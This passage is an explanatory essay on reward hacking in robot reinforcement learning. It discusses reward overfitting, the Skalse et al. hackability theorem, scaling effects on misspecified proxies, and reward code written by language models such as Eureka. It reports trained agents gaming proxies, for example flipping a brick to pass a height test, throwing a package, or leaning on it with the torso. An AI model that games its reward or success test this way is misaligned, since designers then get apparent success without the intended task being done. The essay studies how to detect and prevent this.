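Participants also tended to *overfit* their rewards, choosing ones that suited the algorithm and settings they were using but worked less well with others. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to test every reward that each participant had tried. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant's discarded reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 steps over all of training, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one.

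The 68% figure depends on the threshold for "much better," which was fairly low: 20,000 extra fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four per 200-step episode.

In a larger experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. A designer who patches a reward until it works may therefore have found one that works only with a particular discount factor.

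It is unclear how well these figures carry over to grasping. A robotics engineer usually has more than an hour and can watch videos of the robot. But grasping rewards often have many more than four numbers to choose. On a small grid, an engineer can also calculate the best policy for a reward and check it. Nobody can do that for a robot hand with 24 joints, so a similar mistake would be harder to notice.

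### The formal definition of hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on a proxy reward. For a policy $\pi$, let $J_1(\pi)$ be its average return under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

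$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Suppose the proxy return is the share of episodes in which a brick passes a height test, and the true return is the share in which the robot lifts it. A policy that lifts the brick but drops it in one episode out of five scores 0.8 on both. A policy that flips the brick scores 0.95 on the proxy return and 0 on the true return. The two rewards are hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

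Now suppose the designer patches the proxy so that flipping earns only 0.5:

| Policy | Original proxy | Patched proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled lifting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flipping | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clumsy lifting, which succeeds in 40% of episodes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Skilled lifting now scores higher than flipping. But a robot that is still learning and lifts the brick in only 40% of episodes can raise its proxy return by switching to flipping, even though its true return then falls to zero. If the designer reduced the reward for flipping to 0.1, robots that lift the brick even less often could still gain by switching. To remove the loophole completely, the designer would have to make flipping worth no more than doing nothing.

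### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem by Skalse and colleagues generalises this example to the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random. On this set, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that every policy gets the same return, or if both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) A constant reward is useless for training, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is effectively the true reward.

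The reason is that a policy's return depends in a simple way on how often it takes each action in each state:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state, counting later visits less.

Each policy can be treated as a point on a map, with these frequencies as its coordinates. Each reward is then a plane over the map. If two planes rise in exactly the same direction, any step that raises one reward also raises the other. If their directions differ even slightly, some steps raise one reward and lower the other. Because policies can vary their action probabilities by any small amount, there is always a policy at the end of such a step. A constant reward is a level plane, so no step changes it.

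The same result holds if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy return, or only those that act almost without randomness. Potential-based shaping does not solve this problem, because it preserves any fault in the reward it is added to.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result changes when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or ordering all the policies as the true reward does. If the robot in the example could only lift skilfully, flip or do nothing, the patched reward would be such a proxy. Flipping would still earn more patched reward than doing nothing, but the true reward is 0 for both, so switching from doing nothing to flipping would do no harm.

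Finding such a proxy can still be difficult, as Skalse and colleagues show with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy gives 1 for each clean room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth less (2.5 rather than 3). Whether the proxy is safe therefore depends on the rooms' exact values, which it leaves out.

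The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find a hack, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. They say that people have usually managed to avoid hacking in practice, and that their definition of hackability may be too strict. For example, it counts a reward for washing dishes as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, although a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find that policy.

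*Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly objects that the definition of an unhackable proxy is clearly too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from ones unrelated to the goal and set a level of true reward below which a policy counts as hacking. Under a rule like that, a policy that lifts the brick in 78% of episodes instead of 80% would probably not count as reward hacking, even if its proxy return had gone up.

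The theorem implies that a designer cannot be sure from a patched reward's formula alone that a higher score means better grasping, unless the reward ranks all policies correctly. Experiments are needed to find out how often this causes trouble.

### Whether more capable policies exploit rewards more

A loophole may stay hidden because the policy isn't yet good enough to use it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained policies of different sizes on them, and also measured the true reward.

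In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged the car they controlled, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway could stay fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never completed its journey.

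Training on five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward. For four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a certain network size, so it would have been hard to predict from smaller networks. Training on the other four proxies did not lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, larger networks flew better and scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward, although some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

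None of these tasks involved a robot arm, and there seems to be no equivalent test for grasping. Such a test would involve training policies of several sizes on the same faulty grasping reward and counting how many real grasps each one makes.

The earlier cases suggest that whether a better learner would stop exploiting a loophole depends on the reward. A better learner would probably have moved on from flipping the Lego brick to stacking it, but in the experiment by Hundt and colleagues it might only have removed and replaced the top cube more efficiently. A designer who patches a reward using a small network and a short training run could therefore encounter a new loophole after switching to a larger network.

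### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now do much of the writing and patching of rewards. In Eureka (2023), a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, picks the best, and gives the model statistics on each term of the reward, which the model uses to write the next set. *Text2Reward* (2023) describes a related method, in which a language model turns a written goal into reward code and people can suggest improvements after seeing the results. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, its rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better.

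Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, compared Eureka with hand-written rewards and with their own system, the Reward Design Agent. Like Eureka, this system writes reward code, but it splits the instruction into subtasks and uses a vision-language model to describe what went wrong in videos of the trained policies. It then revises the reward based on that description.

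The tests built into each benchmark measured success. Another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, also scored how well videos of the robot matched the instruction, from 0 to 1. The first two columns of results cover 12 tabletop tasks, and the last two cover four tasks for a simulated humanoid robot.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop match | Humanoid success | Humanoid match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
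| People (detailed rewards from the benchmarks) | 74% | 0.68 | 5% or 8% | 0.16 or 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | 52% | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

The paper gives two different sets of figures for the hand-written humanoid rewards, but both are far below the others.

On the tabletop tasks, the rewards written by language models clearly did better than the hand-written ones, and the scores show little sign of widespread exploitation. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the automated systems tried 20 rewards for each task, in five rounds of four, and trained a policy on every one. The hand-written rewards came with the benchmark, and nobody adjusted them to the learning algorithm that Lee and colleagues used. How well a reward works can depend strongly on the algorithm, so part of the difference may come from the search and not from skill at writing rewards.

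### The package that flew to its target

The humanoid tasks provide clearer evidence of exploitation. In one, the robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot instead threw the package to the target, which met the benchmark's success test without following the instruction.

Lee and colleagues blame the statistics that Eureka gives its language model as feedback. These do not show how the robot moved, so very different behaviours can produce similar numbers. When Lee and colleagues added video analysis to Eureka, the average score for how well the robot's behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.35 to 0.82 across this task and a tabletop task.

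Their own system had a similar problem early in its search, when it produced a robot that delivered the package every time by leaning on it with its torso. From the videos, the vision-language model reported that the hands were barely touching the package. The system then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the weaker of the two hand-contact readings, so that term gave no reward for pushing without both hands. The match with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search.

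This automates the same cycle of watching and patching. It is faster than patching by hand, but each patch still responds to behaviour that has already appeared in a video. The match scores may also be unreliable, because Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions themselves and their system used one OpenAI model to improve the match and another to score it. If both models tend to miss the same faults, the scores will be too high.

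### Who writes the success test

An automated search also needs a way to decide which reward is best. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the benchmark designers had written the success tests, using rules such as whether an object was close enough to its target. A language model may therefore write every term of the training reward while a formula written by a person still defines success.

If that formula is wrong, the search can make matters worse. Suppose a system selects rewards by success rate, and its success test measures the height of the wrong face of a brick. One reward produces a robot that lifts the brick and passes in 80% of episodes, and another produces a robot that flips it and passes in 95%. The system will choose the second reward. If each of 20 candidate rewards independently had a 10% chance of producing a robot that flips the brick, there would be an 88% chance that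 at least one did ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). Eureka's candidates are not independent, since later ones build on earlier ones, but trying more rewards still creates more chances for a faulty test to select a bad one.

Turcato and colleagues have GPT-4 write the success test as well as the reward. A person still has to define success and failure first, but does so in words instead of a formula. The description includes details of the geometry because these are hard to infer from the simulator's code.

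Their method also adds a large reward for success,

$$R_F = 10\,T\,\max(B,\,1)$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode and $B$ is the sum of the positive shaping terms at that moment. In an episode of 100 steps with $B = 2$, success earns 2,000. If the shaping terms were never higher earlier in the episode, they can have earned at most 200 in total. This gives the robot a strong reason to finish the task instead of lingering in a well-rewarded state, as the Lego robot did. But it makes the success test matter even more. If GPT-4 misread "raise the brick 3 cm" and measured the wrong face, the robot would earn the 2,000 for a flip.

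The Reward Design Agent selects rewards during its search using the vision-language model's scores instead of a coded success test. It therefore depends on a learned judge, which can make the mistakes described in the previous section.

### The case for hand-written rewards

Many hand-written rewards do work. They produced reliable stacking in the Lego study and grasps that usually held on the real hand trained by Kumar and colleagues. Even in the comparison that favoured language models, hand-written rewards achieved 74% success on the tabletop tasks. Published cases of reward hacking are a poor guide to how common it is, because people are more likely to write about a failure such as the flipped brick than about a reward that worked.

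A robot in use also runs only one policy, while the theorem by Skalse and colleagues concerns every policy that training could produce. If the chosen policy grasps properly, it doesn't matter in practice that another policy could have earned the same reward by flipping the object. When designers find a loophole in simulation, fixing it takes some time and computing power but breaks no objects. Skalse and colleagues recommend training in a safe, controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

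This defence depends on a validation test that does not share the reward's faulty measurements or the simulator's errors. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward that states the real task and another that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the training reward freely and judge each policy by the task reward. For grasping, the task reward could be based on pulling the held object, or on a person checking trials on the real robot.

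The validation also applies only to the policy that was tested. If the designer retrains the robot with a larger network, a different discount factor or new objects, the same reward code may produce different behaviour, so the designer needs to repeat the tests.
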